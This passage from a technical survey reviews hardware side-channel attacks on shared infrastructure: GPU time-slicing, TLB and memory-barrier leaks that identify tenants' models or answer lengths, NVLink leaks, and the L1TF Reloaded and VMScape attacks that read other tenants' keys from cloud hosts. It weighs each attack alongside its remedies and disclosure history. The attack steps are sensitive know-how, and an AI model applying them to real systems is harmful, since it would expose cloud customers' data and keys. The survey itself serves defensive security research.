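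| Weiss and colleagues | L1 cache during the output lookup | SMT; shared tokenizer code; test prompts | Gist of 30% of openings in a live test |

The results are not directly comparable because each group measured success differently. The last attack in the table has the fewest requirements for the model and its software, but it also gets the least information from each token, which helps explain why its results are the weakest.

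### Attackers with more access

A host administrator can obtain much cleaner traces. In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) attacked a language model in a virtual machine protected by TDX, one of Intel's trusted execution environments. The model ran on PowerInfer, which saves work by skipping neurons that a token does not activate. The host can block pages of the virtual machine's memory and see when the model accesses them, which reveals the active neurons without any need to measure time. Watching 100 neurons was enough to recover prompts and answers almost completely.

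An ordinary user cannot block another program's memory in this way. But skipping neurons also changes which weights the model reads, and Jo and colleagues note that cache monitoring could reveal this, though they did not test it. Other optimisations that skip work for some tokens could create the same kind of leak.

*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack from an unprivileged account on the host against models that compress earlier conversation into a fixed-size memory. The attacker inferred a user's age from the power consumption of a whole GPU but did not recover any text. The service also had to let the attacker submit repeated requests to the user's session. Because the attack relied on power readings and this unusual access, it does not show that an ordinary user can read a conversation through timing. The paper's other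 hardware test required physical access to the device.

### Hiding the lookup

Software can stop Gao and colleagues' attack by loading a private copy of the model instead of sharing the file's memory. In their tests, this made llama.cpp 17 per cent slower to load and used nearly 32 per cent more memory when two or more copies ran at once. The operating system must also not merge identical memory pages afterwards, because that would restore the sharing. Alternatively, the system can let only approved programs share the file. Ordinary file permissions can do this if the spying program runs under a different user account, but a malicious plug-in usually runs under the victim's account.

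Doing the embedding lookup on the GPU, as Transformers does, also keeps it out of the CPU's caches. Gao and colleagues suggest that attacks on GPU caches might still reveal the lookup, though less precisely. Neither change protects the output table, which stays on the CPU.

Weiss and colleagues suggest shuffling that table's entries while the model runs or restarting the model often. Both make the spy's knowledge out of date, but the spy can learn the new layout with another few minutes of prompts. Restarts also make users wait while the model loads. The researchers also suggest disabling SMT and partitioning or randomising the cache.

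Encryption software often avoids such leaks by reading every entry in a table at each lookup and keeping only the one it needs, so its memory accesses don't depend on the secret. Weiss and colleagues do not propose this, but it looks practical for the output table. With 32,000 entries of 32 bytes, each lookup would read about 1 megabyte. At 100 tokens a second, that is 100 megabytes a second, a small fraction of what a desktop computer's memory can deliver. If the entries only point to text stored elsewhere, the software would also have to read all of that text at each lookup. Nobody appears to have measured how much this would slow a real tokenizer.

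Loading the table into the cache just before each lookup would take less work but be less safe. Bruhns defeated this kind of protection in encryption software with CacheSniper, an unprivileged attack that removes the data from the cache between loading and use. The attack works only on processors with TSX, an Intel feature for grouping memory operations. Even without such an attack, a 1-megabyte table would not fit in an L1 cache of 32 or 48 kilobytes.

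The embedding table is too large to read in full for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B it has about 128,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, or roughly 1 gigabyte at 16 bits per number. At 100 tokens a second, the software would have to read 100 gigabytes a second, more than most desktop memory can deliver. Jo and colleagues mention hash-based embeddings, which calculate a token's vector instead of looking it up, but developers would have to build this into the model. Running all 64 experts in DeepSeek-V2 Lite for every token, instead of six, would hide the choice of experts but increase that part of the computation more than tenfold.

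## What can tenants who share a GPU learn about each other's models?

A tenant can often tell which of a list of known models another tenant on the same GPU is running. On some data-centre GPUs, the tenant can also count the tokens in that model's answers. Five papers from 2023 to 2026 describe leaks between users of NVIDIA hardware, including in the sharing mode that NVIDIA designed to keep tenants apart. None of the attacks recovered another tenant's text or weights.

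The patches described earlier protect the CPU. They don't affect these leaks, because a GPU has its own caches and scheduler.

### Four ways to share one GPU

By default, programs that share a GPU take turns, which is called time slicing. During its turn, a program has all the compute units to itself, but the caches and memory still hold what the previous program left there. The length of a turn depends on how much work the program had ready.

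Small programs leave most of the GPU idle during their turns. To use that idle capacity, NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several of them at once, so they compete for the same caches and memory. MPS works only for programs written with CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general-purpose computing on GPUs. A program that draws graphics, such as a browser, still takes turns with the whole MPS group. In *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023), Zhang, Allen and colleagues advise against MPS for users who do not trust one another, partly because one program's errors can affect the others.

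Clouds tend to use two other methods. NVIDIA's virtual GPU software (vGPU) gives each virtual machine a fixed portion of the GPU's memory, and the machines take turns using the compute units. *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, 2026) reports that Microsoft Azure, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Vultr rent out virtual machines of this kind.

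Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA introduced with the A100 in 2020, splits the hardware of one GPU into as many as seven instances that run at the same time. Each instance has its own compute units, memory and section of the L2 cache, which all the compute units would otherwise share. The instances still share one connection to the CPU, and researchers have found other ways one instance can affect another.

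| Sharing mode | What a tenant has to itself | What tenants have in common | What researchers have inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time slicing | Compute units during its turn | Caches, memory and the schedule | Which model a neighbour is training |
| MPS | Very little | Compute units, caches and memory | Web pages, because browsers still take turns |
| vGPU | A portion of memory; compute units during its turn | Caches and the schedule | Web pages and positions in a game |
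| MIG | Compute units, L2 cache section and memory | Connection to the CPU; some effects of memory operations | Which model a neighbour is running and how long its answers are |

### Timing a neighbour's turn

Programs that share a GPU through time slicing take turns using it, and one program can measure how long another's turns last. In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) used these measurements to identify the neural network that another program was training. The attacking program ran on the same computer as the victim and had no special privileges. They tested the attack on three consumer graphics cards, the RTX 2080 Ti, 3080 and 4090.

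The attacker needs a clock that keeps running while the neighbour uses the GPU. On the 4090's generation of cards, the GPU's cycle counter stops during another program's turn. But CUDA has a function that lets programmers time their own tasks, and its readings include other programs' turns.

Kim and colleagues first worked out how long a turn can last. They ran an empty loop beside another program and made it gradually longer. Loops of up to 2 milliseconds took the same time as they did alone. From 2.1 milliseconds on, they took noticeably longer, because the GPU stopped the loop partway through and gave the other program a turn. A loop of 2.5 milliseconds therefore always contains one interruption, and its total time is

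T = 2.5 + s + 0.2 milliseconds,

where s is the length of the neighbour's turn and 0.2 is the overhead. A reading of 3.2 milliseconds means that the neighbour ran for 0.5 milliseconds, and a reading of 4.5 means that it ran for 1.8. By repeating the loop, the attacker gets a new reading every few milliseconds. The loop uses almost no memory or cache, so the method does not depend on competition for either.

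Training repeats the same calculations for one group of images after another, which gives each network a recurring pattern of turn lengths. VGG-13, for instance, has two more layers than VGG-11, and its pattern spans more readings. The test covered 20 image-recognition networks with roughly 1 million to 144 million parameters. The attacker recorded 100 training passes of each network in advance and used them to train a classifier.

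Kim and colleagues report the results as F1 scores. These combine precision (how often the attacker is right when naming a given model) with recall (how many of that model's runs the attacker finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The average over the three cards was 94.40 per cent. The result was similar whether the victim trained on the images the attacker had used (94.80 per cent) or on different ones (94.00 per cent).

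In what the paper calls "model recovery", the attacker only picks one name from a list of 20, which reveals at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. By comparison, the DeepCache attack on CPU caches recovered a network's layers and their settings. The classifier also has no "none of these" option, so it would label an unfamiliar network as the known one that looked most similar.

Other programs on the GPU make the attack less accurate. Kim and colleagues ran one, two or three copies of a background program on the RTX 4090, both while recording the known networks and during the attack. The table gives the F1 scores.

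| Background programs while recording | One during the attack | Two during the attack | Three during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 86.99% | 75.39% | 50.16% |
| Two | 69.47% | 82.82% | 70.84% |
| Three | 61.88% | 78.28% | 87.82% |

Even the worst result is well above the 5 per cent expected from guessing. Steady noise hardly weakened the attack, which scored slightly better with three background programs throughout than with one. Its score fell more when the amount of noise changed. Kim and colleagues point out that an ordinary user can see the number of active programs in NVIDIA's monitoring tool, so an attacker could prepare a classifier for each noise level and use the matching one.

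In a second test, the attack identified which of 200 websites a Chrome user was opening, with 92.11 per cent accuracy under normal time slicing and 93.56 per cent with MPS on. MPS did not protect the user because Chrome is a graphics program and still takes turns on the GPU. Two CUDA programs under MPS do not take turns, so this method would reveal nothing about a model running under MPS alongside the attacker's program. Kim and colleagues did not test language models, or any model that was answering queries rather than training.

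### Leftovers in a virtual GPU

Tenants of a virtual GPU can measure turn lengths too. Jin and colleagues found that turn lengths varied considerably on Azure and Vultr, which suggests that both companies use vGPU's default "best effort" policy, under which virtual machines compete for time on the GPU. On the researchers' own server, turn lengths hardly varied under the two alternative policies, equal share and fixed share. The signal that Kim and colleagues used is therefore present on at least some rented GPUs, though neither group tried to use it to identify a model there.

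Jin and colleagues instead attacked the caches that store address translations. Programs use virtual addresses, which the GPU converts into physical ones. It keeps recent conversions in three levels of translation lookaside buffers (TLBs). The whole GPU shares the last level, which has 256 sets with eight slots each on the A10, a common choice for vGPU services.

The attack is a form of Prime+Probe. The attacker fills all 256 sets before its turn ends and, on its next turn, uses access times to count how many of the eight slots in each set the victim has replaced. Most earlier attacks of this type recorded only whether a set had changed. This one counts slots because a program that draws graphics touches nearly every set in a single turn. One round of probing and refilling takes about 0.1 milliseconds, and most turns lasted about 2 milliseconds.

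Memory was the main obstacle. Under vGPU, CUDA programs receive memory in 2-megabyte pages, so one slot covers 32 megabytes. Filling any chosen set would require 32 × 8 × 256 megabytes, or 64 gigabytes, but an A10 has only 24 gigabytes and each virtual machine gets a fraction of that. The researchers found a way to obtain 64-kilobyte pages, which lowers the requirement to about 2 gigabytes.

The researchers tested the attack on their own server, set up like a machine rented from Azure, with a third of an A10 for each tenant. The attacker had full control of its own virtual machine but no rights on the host or in the victim's machine. It was 91 per cent accurate at identifying which of 100 websites the victim was visiting. In the game Counter-Strike 2, it could tell whether an opponent was standing still in ambush and which of six hiding places the opponent had chosen. The published hiding-place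 results cover only one correct position on each of four maps.

The researchers did not attack a machine-learning model. Reading a conversation this way looks unlikely, because a slot covers too much memory and the attacker gets only one reading per turn. A 32-megabyte slot would cover about 4,000 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B's embedding table. Recognising a known model by how it uses memory seems more realistic, and an earlier attack on the same kind of cache supports this.

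### A translation cache that MIG did not divide

That earlier attack crossed MIG's partitions. Zhang and colleagues found that all MIG instances on an A30 or A100 shared the last-level TLB, although NVIDIA had described MIG as giving each instance a separate path through the entire memory system.

Researchers built a covert channel and tested it on Puzl Cloud, a commercial service. They opened several accounts, obtained instances on one A100 and sent data between two of them at 31 kilobits a second, with an error rate of 0.23 per cent. When the sending tenant trained a neural network at the same time, the rate fell to 25 kilobits a second. These rates are for malicious software secretly sending data out of a victim's instance, not for an outsider spying on it.

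Zhang and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of a side channel on an A30. While one instance trained ResNet-50, a network of about 25 million parameters, a program in another instance recorded activity in the shared TLB. A classifier used the first 30 seconds of the recording to identify which of six software frameworks, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, the victim was using, with 100 per cent accuracy. It was still correct when the victim used a different network or set of images.

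The leak is strongest during start-up. Once a program has been running for a while, it finds nearly all its translations in the TLB level above the shared one, so it rarely uses the shared level. MIG instances do not share that upper level, which can cover 64 gigabytes of memory, and no instance had more than 40. An attacker who arrives after the model has loaded would therefore see little.

NVIDIA has since described the TLB channel as closed on its next generation of data-centre GPUs, Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200.

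### Kernel launches that cross a partition

*Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) reports a different leak on Hopper, where a tenant in one MIG instance on an H100 can detect when a program in another instance launches a kernel (a small GPU program). The attacker has only unprivileged access to its own instance, shares no data with the victim and does not need to run on the same CPU.

The cause is an instruction called a memory barrier, which makes a program's earlier memory operations finish before any later ones begin. NVIDIA's driver appears to issue barriers whenever it launches a kernel. On the H100, a barrier issued in one instance affects the L2 cache sections of all instances.

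Gu and colleagues first noticed that one GPU instance could affect another while using NVIDIA's profiling tool. A simple counting loop in one instance made about 2,000 requests to the L2 cache. When another instance kept launching kernels, the count for the same loop rose to about 43,000, and nearly all the extra requests were barriers. The partitions did stop ordinary Prime+Probe, since reading and writing data in one instance never pushed data out of another's cache. The one exception was that the GPU empties every instance's L2 cache when a program ends, but this happens too rarely to be of much use to an attacker.

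The profiling tool normally requires special rights, so the researchers looked for an effect on timing instead. One type of load instruction took 0.7 per cent longer (about 11 cycles in roughly 1,600) while the neighbour launched kernels. Ordinary loads slowed almost as much, but their timing varied too widely to be reliable. The attacker can detect the small difference by running thousands of loads at once and averaging their times.

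### From launches to answer lengths

Gu and colleagues used the timing of GPU kernel launches to distinguish 20 models from the Hugging Face library, none with more than about 3 billion parameters. One run of GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, launched about 19,000 kernels. The researchers recorded 300 three-second traces for each model, with varying prompts, and achieved an average F1 score of 94.28 per cent.

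As in the attack on time slicing, the classifier can choose only from models that the attacker has already recorded. Identifying the model can still reveal what the victim is doing, because some models specialise in one task, such as translation. Some services also choose a model according to the user's question, so an attacker who identifies the model learns something about the question.

The traces also show when the model moves from processing the prompt (prefill) to generating its response (decoding). During prefill, each kernel processes the whole prompt, so launches are far apart. During decoding, each kernel processes only one new token and finishes quickly, so launches come closer together and slow the attacker's loads more.

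The length of the decode phase reveals the number of tokens in the answer. For GPT-Neo answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the attack found the exact number 97.4 per cent of the time. Each additional token took roughly 0.06 seconds, about 300 times the interval between the attacker's readings in the model-identification test. A service that generates tokens faster would leave less margin for timing error. The attacker also has to know which model is running and have measured how quickly it generates tokens.

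Prompt length is harder to determine, because each extra token lengthens the prefill phase only slightly. With GPT-Neo, the attack could distinguish prompts whose lengths differed by about 15 tokens with over 90 per cent accuracy, but with Llama-3.2 1B, the prefill phase was too short to measure well. Prompt length and answer length can suggest the type of task. A long prompt with a short answer may be a request for a summary, while a short prompt with a long answer is more likely to be a request to write something.

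These results assume the model handles one request at a time. When a service processes a batch, each decoding step produces one token for every request in it. The signal drops a little each time an answer ends, so the attacker may be able to list the answer lengths but cannot match them to prompts. Gu and colleagues argue that people use MIG mainly for lightly loaded models, where a batch of one is common. That is plausible for a model with a single user. But a small model with many users also fits in one MIG instance, and its owner has good reason to batch requests because batching uses the hardware more efficiently.

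The main tests did not include the noise that other tenants would add. The researchers measured the effect of that noise only on their covert channel, whose capacity fell from a peak of 1.57 kilobits a second to between 0.77 and 0.93 when two other tenants each launched 1,000 to 3,000 kernels a second. A language model may launch kernels faster than that. GPT-Neo would launch more than 6,000 a second if its 19,000 launches fit into a three-second trace. The attack's accuracy alongside other busy language models is therefore unknown.

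Gu and colleagues came closest to revealing a prompt's content with an attack on Switch-Base-8, a mixture-of-experts model with fewer than a billion parameters. They chose 20 prompts of equal length whose tokens the model routed to different experts, and the attack identified which prompt the model was processing with an F1 score of 99 per cent. The classifier had trained on recordings of the same 20 prompts, so the result falls far short of reading an unknown prompt. However, the attack needs only timing, while the GPU version of MoEcho, an earlier attack on experts, needed access to performance counters.

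The H200 behaved like the H100. On the A100 and A30, barriers also cross the partitions, but launching a kernel does not trigger one. Two cooperating programs can therefore still communicate by issuing barriers deliberately, but another tenant cannot detect a language model's kernel launches this way. Some other operations, such as copying data to or from the GPU, do trigger barriers on these older GPUs. A model too large for its instance's memory might copy data often enough to leak information, though Gu and colleagues did not test one.

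### Links between GPUs

Large models often run on several GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) showed that this traffic can leak information even when the attacker and victim use different GPUs. If both GPUs belong to the same server or virtual machine, the attacker can time its own transfers, which slow down when the victim is using the same link.

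Two cooperating programs could send 70.59 kilobits a second this way with 4.78 per cent of the bits wrong, which is about 51 kilobits of useful data a second by the capacity formula given earlier. The researchers also identified which of 18 programs, including deep-learning models, a victim was running, with an F1 score of 97.78 per cent. They describe using NVLink's traffic counters for this, but if the driver restricts access to them, a program can estimate the traffic from the speed of its own transfers.

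On Google Cloud, researchers found a leak between separate virtual machines whose GPUs had an unused link between them. The attacker could not use timing because it could not send data over the victim's link, but traffic counters revealed which of a set of 3D characters the victim was drawing, with an F1 score above 88 per cent. The attacker read the counters by installing an older NVIDIA driver in its own virtual machine, which major clouds allow. This leak is better described as a failure of access control than as a timing channel.

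The *NVBleed* tests used the P100 and V100 GPUs, which date from 2016 and 2017. The paper leaves newer versions of NVLink, and the switches that connect GPUs in more recent servers, to future work.

### Remedies and their limits

| Leak | Remedy | Who can apply it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of turns | Equal turns of fixed length | Operator | Wastes time when a program has little to do |
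| Length of turns | Restricted or less precise timing function | NVIDIA | Attackers may find another clock |
| TLB under vGPU | Empty the TLB after every turn | NVIDIA | Every program has to rebuild its translations each turn |
| TLB under vGPU | Access random addresses during sensitive work | Victim | Extra memory traffic |
| TLB under MIG | Monitor the TLB and add noise when an attack appears | Operator | Occupies one instance and uses more power |
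| Memory barriers | Issue random barriers from a second instance | Victim | Cost of the second instance |
| Memory barriers | Combine the work into fewer, longer kernels | Victim | Much rewriting, and many libraries are closed |
| NVLink traffic | Restrict the counters and make clocks coarser | Operator and NVIDIA | An older driver can bypass the restriction on counters |

Zhang and colleagues built and tested the monitor for MIG. It disrupted their covert channel without slowing another tenant, whose training run took about 79 minutes with or without it. A victim could also defend against the barrier leak by inserting random barriers into its own program, which avoids paying for a second instance. However, barriers slow memory access far more in the instance that issues them than in the others.

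Giving tenants equal turns on the GPU would be the simplest change for an operator, since vGPU already offers this as a setting. Equal turns hide how much of each turn a neighbour needs, the quantity Kim and colleagues measured. They do not remove what the neighbour leaves in the TLB, so Jin and colleagues' attack could continue. A tenant can watch for that attack by timing its own accesses to widely spaced addresses. Normal use rarely causes frequent TLB misses, so a sudden increase would be a reason to pause or move to another machine.

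NVIDIA told Kim and colleagues that leaks of this kind are hard to remove entirely without a large loss of performance. For sensitive work, it recommended MIG or confidential computing, which protects a workload from the host. Kim and colleagues also recommend MIG, saying that tasks in one instance do not affect those in another. MIG ends the turn-taking between tenants that their attack depends on. But on an H100 or H200, switching to MIG would expose a language model to Gu and colleagues' attack, which can also reveal the length of its answers. On an A100, tenants would still share the TLB, although it reveals less about a model that has finished loading. Gu and colleagues could not test MIG together with confidential computing because NVIDIA had not yet released the driver for using both.

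Zhang and colleagues reported the shared TLB to NVIDIA in October 2022. NVIDIA opened an investigation but had sent them no update by the time they published. NVIDIA judged the vGPU attack "not a bug" and lifted its embargo in March 2025, though it said newer designs would isolate TLBs better. This leaves existing A10 customers to rely on their own precautions. For the barrier leak, NVIDIA asked for a three-month delay before publication and gave no details of any fix for Hopper. Gu and colleagues saw the same behaviour with every driver they tried, from August 2024 to July 2025.

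NVIDIA also told Gu and colleagues that its newer Blackwell GPUs isolate MIG instances more strongly, which lowers the attack's signal-to-noise ratio. That makes an attack slower or less accurate but does not necessarily stop it, because an attacker can average more readings. Gu and colleagues did not test a Blackwell GPU, so their only evidence for the size of the improvement is NVIDIA's brief description.

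AMD's MI300X has a partitioning feature similar to MIG. Gu and colleagues had no access to one, but they sent their findings to AMD, which investigated and said it would publish a notice advising customers to keep following its existing guidance on side channels. Kim and colleagues expect their attack on time slicing to work on AMD and Intel GPUs as well, because programs take turns on them in a similar way and both offer comparable timing functions. Intel's drivers use turns of 5 milliseconds by default, so an attacker on an Intel GPU would need a longer loop and get fewer readings per second.

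## Can a cloud tenant still read another tenant's memory on a patched host?

In 2025 a tenant could still read another tenant's memory on some cloud servers that had all the standard patches. In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues rented virtual machines on Google Cloud and used one to copy a web server's private key out of another. The copying took 15 hours on average under heavy background load. Google has since blocked the attack, which combined two flaws that cloud providers had considered under control since 2018.

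The attacks in earlier sections infer what a victim is doing from how it uses shared hardware. The attacks in this section read the victim's stored data, which requires a flaw in transient execution as well as a shared cache, and they use a timing channel to get the data out.

The researchers targeted a web server's key, a disk-encryption key and a login token. None of them tried these attacks on an AI workload. In principle, an attacker could use the same methods to read a prompt held in memory or a key that protects a model's weights.

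### Two fixes with a gap between them

The first flaw is L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), the reason hosts flush the L1 cache. A virtual machine numbers its physical memory separately from the host, and the processor converts those numbers into real addresses using a table that the host controls. If the virtual machine marks an address as invalid, an affected processor skips that table, briefly treats the number as a real address on the host, and fetches whatever the L1 data cache holds for it. The attacker can therefore pick any address in the server's memory, but can read its data only if the data is already in the L1 cache of the attacker's own core.

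The only complete software fix for L1TF is to turn off extended page tables on the host, but providers avoid this because it slows virtual machines too much. Instead, they flush the L1 cache and use core scheduling to keep other tenants' secrets out of it.

This leaves a gap when one thread of a core stops running the attacker's virtual machine and runs the hypervisor, the host software that manages virtual machines. The other thread can keep running the attacker's code, and both threads use the same L1 cache. A strict form of core scheduling pauses the second thread whenever this happens, but it is slow. Hertogh and colleagues set out what an attacker can read under each combination of settings, apart from the attacker's own data:

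| L1 flushing | SMT on, no core scheduling | Core scheduling | Strict core scheduling | SMT off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Host and other tenants | Host and other tenants | Host and other tenants | Host and other tenants |
| Conditional | Host and other tenants | Host | Some host data | Some host data |
| Every time | Host and other tenants | Host | Nothing | Nothing |

Timing tests from inside the rented machines indicated that both Google and AWS used conditional flushing with ordinary core scheduling. This combination exposes only data that the hypervisor loads, which is rarely secret. Linux developers had doubted that anyone could exploit such a short overlap in practice.

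The second flaw lets the attacker choose what the hypervisor loads. The first variant of Spectre needs code that makes two reads, one that fetches the secret and one that leaves a trace of it in the cache. Programmers try to remove code that contains both. Code with only the first read, which researchers call half-Spectre, is an array access with a bounds check. It is extremely common and reveals nothing by itself.

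In 2020, Google tried to remove all the half-Spectre code it could find in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Hertogh and colleagues later found a usable example after reading KVM's code for a few hours.

The combined attack, called L1TF Reloaded, uses both threads of one core. The attacker's virtual machine repeatedly sends the hypervisor a request on one thread that makes it briefly load data from an address the attacker has chosen, while the attacker uses L1TF on the other thread to read that data from the cache. The standard Linux hypervisor can address all of the server's memory, so the attacker can read all of it, including other tenants' memory. Core scheduling even helps the attacker, because it places the attacker's two virtual processors on the same core.

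Disabling SMT would stop this version of the attack, but it might not be enough on a host that flushes the cache only conditionally. The code that Hertogh and colleagues exploited is in a part of KVM that does not trigger a conditional flush, so the stolen data could still be in the cache when the attacker's virtual machine resumes, though their attack did not rely on this.

### From one byte a second to a private key

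The attack reads about one byte a second. At that speed, about 95 per cent of bytes were correct on AWS and on the researchers' own server. Only about 50 per cent were correct on Google Cloud, where an additional, undisclosed defence interfered with the signal.

The Google server had about 825 gigabytes of memory, which would take some 26,000 years to read in full, so the attacker has to find the key by following pointers, which are stored memory addresses. The attacker starts at the host's record of their own virtual machine and follows pointers to the list of programs running on the host, then to the victim's virtual machine, the web server inside it and finally the key.

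Misreading a single pointer would send the attacker to the wrong place in memory. If errors are independent, an eight-byte pointer comes out right 66 per cent of the time when 95 per cent of bytes are correct (0.95⁸), but only about 0.4 per cent of the time when half are. The attack program therefore checks its position as it goes. In a list where each entry points to the next and the previous one, for example, it can check that the next entry points back to the current one. The key can be checked too, because it is built from two large prime numbers and a misread number is very unlikely to be prime.

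On mostly idle Google servers, the attack recovered the whole key in 25 of 28 runs, and those 25 took 14.2 hours on average. The first step, finding where the hypervisor's array lies in physical memory, took more than three-quarters of that time. It could take anywhere from half an hour to three days, depending on luck, and all three unsuccessful runs failed at this step. Finding the victim's virtual machine took another 2.6 hours on average, finding the web server 0.3 hours and reading the key 0.4 hours. Once the attacker has found a victim, reading further secrets of that size should take minutes.

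Hertogh and colleagues then added three large virtual machines that kept the server's caches, disks and network busy, while another computer sent the victim's web server 100 requests a second. All ten runs succeeded, in 15.2 hours on average. The one-hour difference from the average on the idle servers is not meaningful because individual times varied widely, with standard deviations of 16.2 hours on the idle servers and 9.9 on the busy one. Many laboratory attacks on shared hardware stop working under this kind of load, so this is unusually strong evidence.

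The attacker had an ordinary customer account, administrator rights only inside its own virtual machine, and no inside information about the host. To protect other customers, the researchers rented whole servers and attacked only their own machines. Google and AWS confirmed that these servers use the same hardware and software as shared ones. The tests therefore show what an attacker can do once on the same server as a victim, but not how to get onto that server, which a later section covers.

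Neither company's monitoring systems detected the attack during several months of work, although Google had been watching for some kinds of L1TF attack since 2018.

### Why the method found no guest data on AWS

The same attack worked against the AWS hypervisor, with fewer errors than on Google Cloud. It revealed that two other virtual machines were running on the server but leaked none of their contents, because AWS removes tenants' memory from the hypervisor's address space. The attacker therefore cannot make the hypervisor load it.

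This protection depends on exactly what AWS removes. In *Vulnerability Disclosure Report*, sent to the two companies, Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues (2025) describe finding the host's record of another virtual machine. AWS had removed it from the main map of memory, but it was still reachable through a second region. They did not check whether fragments of tenants' data remain elsewhere, such as in the host's input and output buffers. Even harmless host data can help an attacker by revealing the randomised memory layout, which many other attacks have to guess.

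The Linux developers, AWS and Google patched the half-Spectre code. Google also deployed address space isolation (ASI) on its servers with L1TF-vulnerable processors. With ASI, the hypervisor normally runs with a restricted map of memory that leaves out sensitive data. It has to take slower precautions, such as flushing, only when it needs that data and switches to a full map. As with the AWS method, someone has to decide which data is sensitive.

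ASI has been slow to reach ordinary Linux because it reduces performance. An August 2025 news story shared by teleforce (2025) was headlined "Linux Address Space Isolation Revived After Lowering 70% Performance Hit to 13%." According to Hertogh and colleagues, permanently removing memory, as AWS does, causes little slowdown.

L1TF affects Intel server processors up to the Skylake generation. The next generation, Cascade Lake, fixes it in hardware. Google's N1 machines use five affected generations, from Sandy Bridge to Skylake, and AWS's C5 machines use either Skylake or Cascade Lake. Affected processors may still power four of AWS's ten Intel-based general-purpose machine types and four of Google's 20. These figures count the types on offer; neither company publishes how many servers are in use.

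Xeons with AMX are newer than all of these, so L1TF Reloaded cannot read a model that runs on AMX. But an older Xeon can be the host processor in a GPU server, where it would handle the server's keys and prompts.

### Is it enough to patch flaws one at a time?

Hertogh and colleagues argue that patching each flaw separately leaves systems open to attacks that combine them. Each of the two defences worked alone but relied on an assumption that the other flaw made false. Flushing and core scheduling were safe as long as the hypervisor did not load secrets while the attacker was running on the same core, and leaving half-Spectre code in place was safe as long as nobody could read what it loaded.

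A 2019 security notice for Xen, another hypervisor, described how this combination might work, and one of its discoverers later demonstrated it on Linux by adding code to the hypervisor. Providers had known of the possibility for six years, but nobody had shown that it worked on unmodified software in a real cloud.

L1TF affects only old processors and will disappear as providers replace them, but other flaws also let a program read data left inside its own core. Two more Intel flaws, MDS and Downfall, followed in 2019 and 2023, and *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) describes a similar flaw in AMD processors. Any of these might replace L1TF in a combined attack, though each has its own patches and nobody has demonstrated an attack using one of them this way in a commercial cloud. The threat of a combined attack is therefore well supported for older Intel servers and plausible for newer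 ones.

Removing the half-Spectre code is also a weak long-term defence. The example in KVM was simple to fix, but developers constantly add new code, and no tool can find all the half-Spectre code in it. Keeping tenants' memory out of the hypervisor's reach doesn't depend on finding every case.

### Branch predictions that pass from guest to host

VMScape, an attack from ETH Zurich, exploits a gap in a Linux defence against the second variant of Spectre. A Linux hypervisor often combines KVM, which runs inside the kernel, with an ordinary program such as QEMU, which imitates the virtual machine's disks and other devices. Linux clears the branch predictor when it switches from one program to another, but the processor can go from running a virtual machine to running its QEMU process without such a switch. QEMU then runs with branch predictions that the virtual machine has prepared.

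In *VMScape*, Graf, Rüegge and colleagues (2026) found this weakness on every generation of AMD's Zen processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 and on Intel's older Coffee Lake chips. According to their abstract, reprinted in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*, a virtual machine on a Zen 4 host read 32 bytes a second from an unmodified QEMU process, and the data included a disk encryption key.

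The whole attack, including finding the key, took 1,092 seconds (about 18 minutes), according to SecurityWeek's *VMScape*, though some other reports give 772 seconds. SC Media reports that 98.7 per cent of the data was correct but the attack succeeded only 43 per cent of the time, so an attacker would need two or three attempts on average.

VMScape reads memory far faster than L1TF Reloaded but can reach less of it. Each virtual machine normally has its own QEMU process, so the attacker can read what the provider's software holds for the attacker's own machine, but not another tenant's memory. That data can still include secrets the provider meant to keep from its customers. The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* also warns that an ordinary user inside a virtual machine might use QEMU to attack that machine's own kernel, which would matter if several people shared one rented machine.

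The Linux fix clears the branch predictor after a virtual machine has run and before QEMU resumes. Linux skips this step if the processor returns to the virtual machine without running QEMU, which limits the slowdown. Linux Journal's *VMScape* reports a slowdown of about 1 per cent for light workloads and 5 per cent or more for those that use disks and networks heavily. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-40300* reports that programs that switch often between the two parts of the hypervisor slow down the most.

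The kernel's list of affected processors adds several Intel generations to those in the abstract, including some parts from Alder Lake onwards, as well as chips from the Chinese company Hygon. Intel says in *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) that existing protections can deal with the problem on its processors and that it worked with Linux developers to apply them to QEMU. If SMT is on, some machines also need a setting that stops one thread from influencing the other's predictions, and Linux warns the administrator if the setting is missing.

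Graf and colleagues demonstrated the attack only on KVM with QEMU. They warned that existing clouds probably contain vulnerable hardware, but they did not show the attack working in a commercial cloud, unlike Hertogh and colleagues, who did so for L1TF Reloaded. The fix has to run on the host, so a cloud tenant cannot apply it.

### Thousands of customers in one process

Some clouds do not give each customer a virtual machine. To start customers' JavaScript and WebAssembly scripts quickly, Cloudflare Workers puts thousands of customers in a single process and relies on V8, the JavaScript engine also used in Chrome, to keep them apart. The processor treats them as one program, so a Spectre attack on another customer does not have to cross a hardware boundary.

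An attacker on this service has fewer tools than a tenant with a virtual machine. A script cannot run the processor's own instructions directly or start a second thread, and its clock stops while it computes. Cloudflare also watches for scripts that behave like Spectre attacks and moves them to separate processes. In an earlier test, Cloudflare found that an attack could still read 120 bits an hour under ideal conditions.

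*Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, August 2026) reported an attack that read up to 12 bits a second, 360 times as fast. Two of the five researchers work at Cloudflare. The group ran the attack on Cloudflare's production servers, which had AMD Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors, and stole a login token from a second script they had placed there themselves.

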